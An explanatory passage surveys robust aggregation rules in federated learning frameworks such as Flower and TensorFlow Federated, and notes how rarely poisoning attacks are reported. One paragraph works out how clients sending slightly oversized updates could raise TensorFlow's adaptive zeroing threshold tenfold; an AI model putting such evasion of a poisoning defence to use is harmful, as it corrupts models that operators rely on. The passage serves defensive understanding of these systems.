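Developers can now use several robust rules without writing the code themselves. Flower's strategy documentation lists Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean alongside plain averaging. Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 platforms and found that most offered no robust rules. They reported Krum or Bulyan only in Flower, IBM's framework and Alibaba's.

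TensorFlow Federated, Google's framework, has a simple protection, although their survey lists none for it. According to TensorFlow's description, its "robust aggregator" replaces extremely large updates with zeros, clips the rest, and computes the mean. *tff.learning.secure_aggregator* combines the same zeroing and clipping with secure aggregation, which would rule out a median.

The cut-off for zeroing adapts during training. In the example from TensorFlow's *Tuning recommended aggregations for learning*, the server estimates the 98th percentile of update sizes and zeroes any update larger than twice that estimate, plus one. This suits the small shares of hostile clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues expect, but attackers who control more than 2% of clients can push the estimate upwards. With the example's settings, if 3% of clients always sent updates slightly larger than the current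 estimate, they could raise it tenfold in about 100 rounds.

Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that averaging was the only aggregation rule in practical use, citing systems at Google, Apple and the Chinese bank WeBank. The base strategy of FLIP, a platform from the London AI Centre, still extends Flower's plain averaging.

There is even less evidence of real attacks. Marchal and colleagues wrote in 2020 that almost nothing was known about practical attacks on widely deployed learning systems. Neither Shejwalkar and colleagues nor Cao and Gong cite a poisoning attack on a working federated system, and Mouri and colleagues call their own scenario, in which malware poisons Google's keyboard, hypothetical. The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence of safety, because an operator whose service loses a few points of accuracy to poisoning may never find out that it could have done better.
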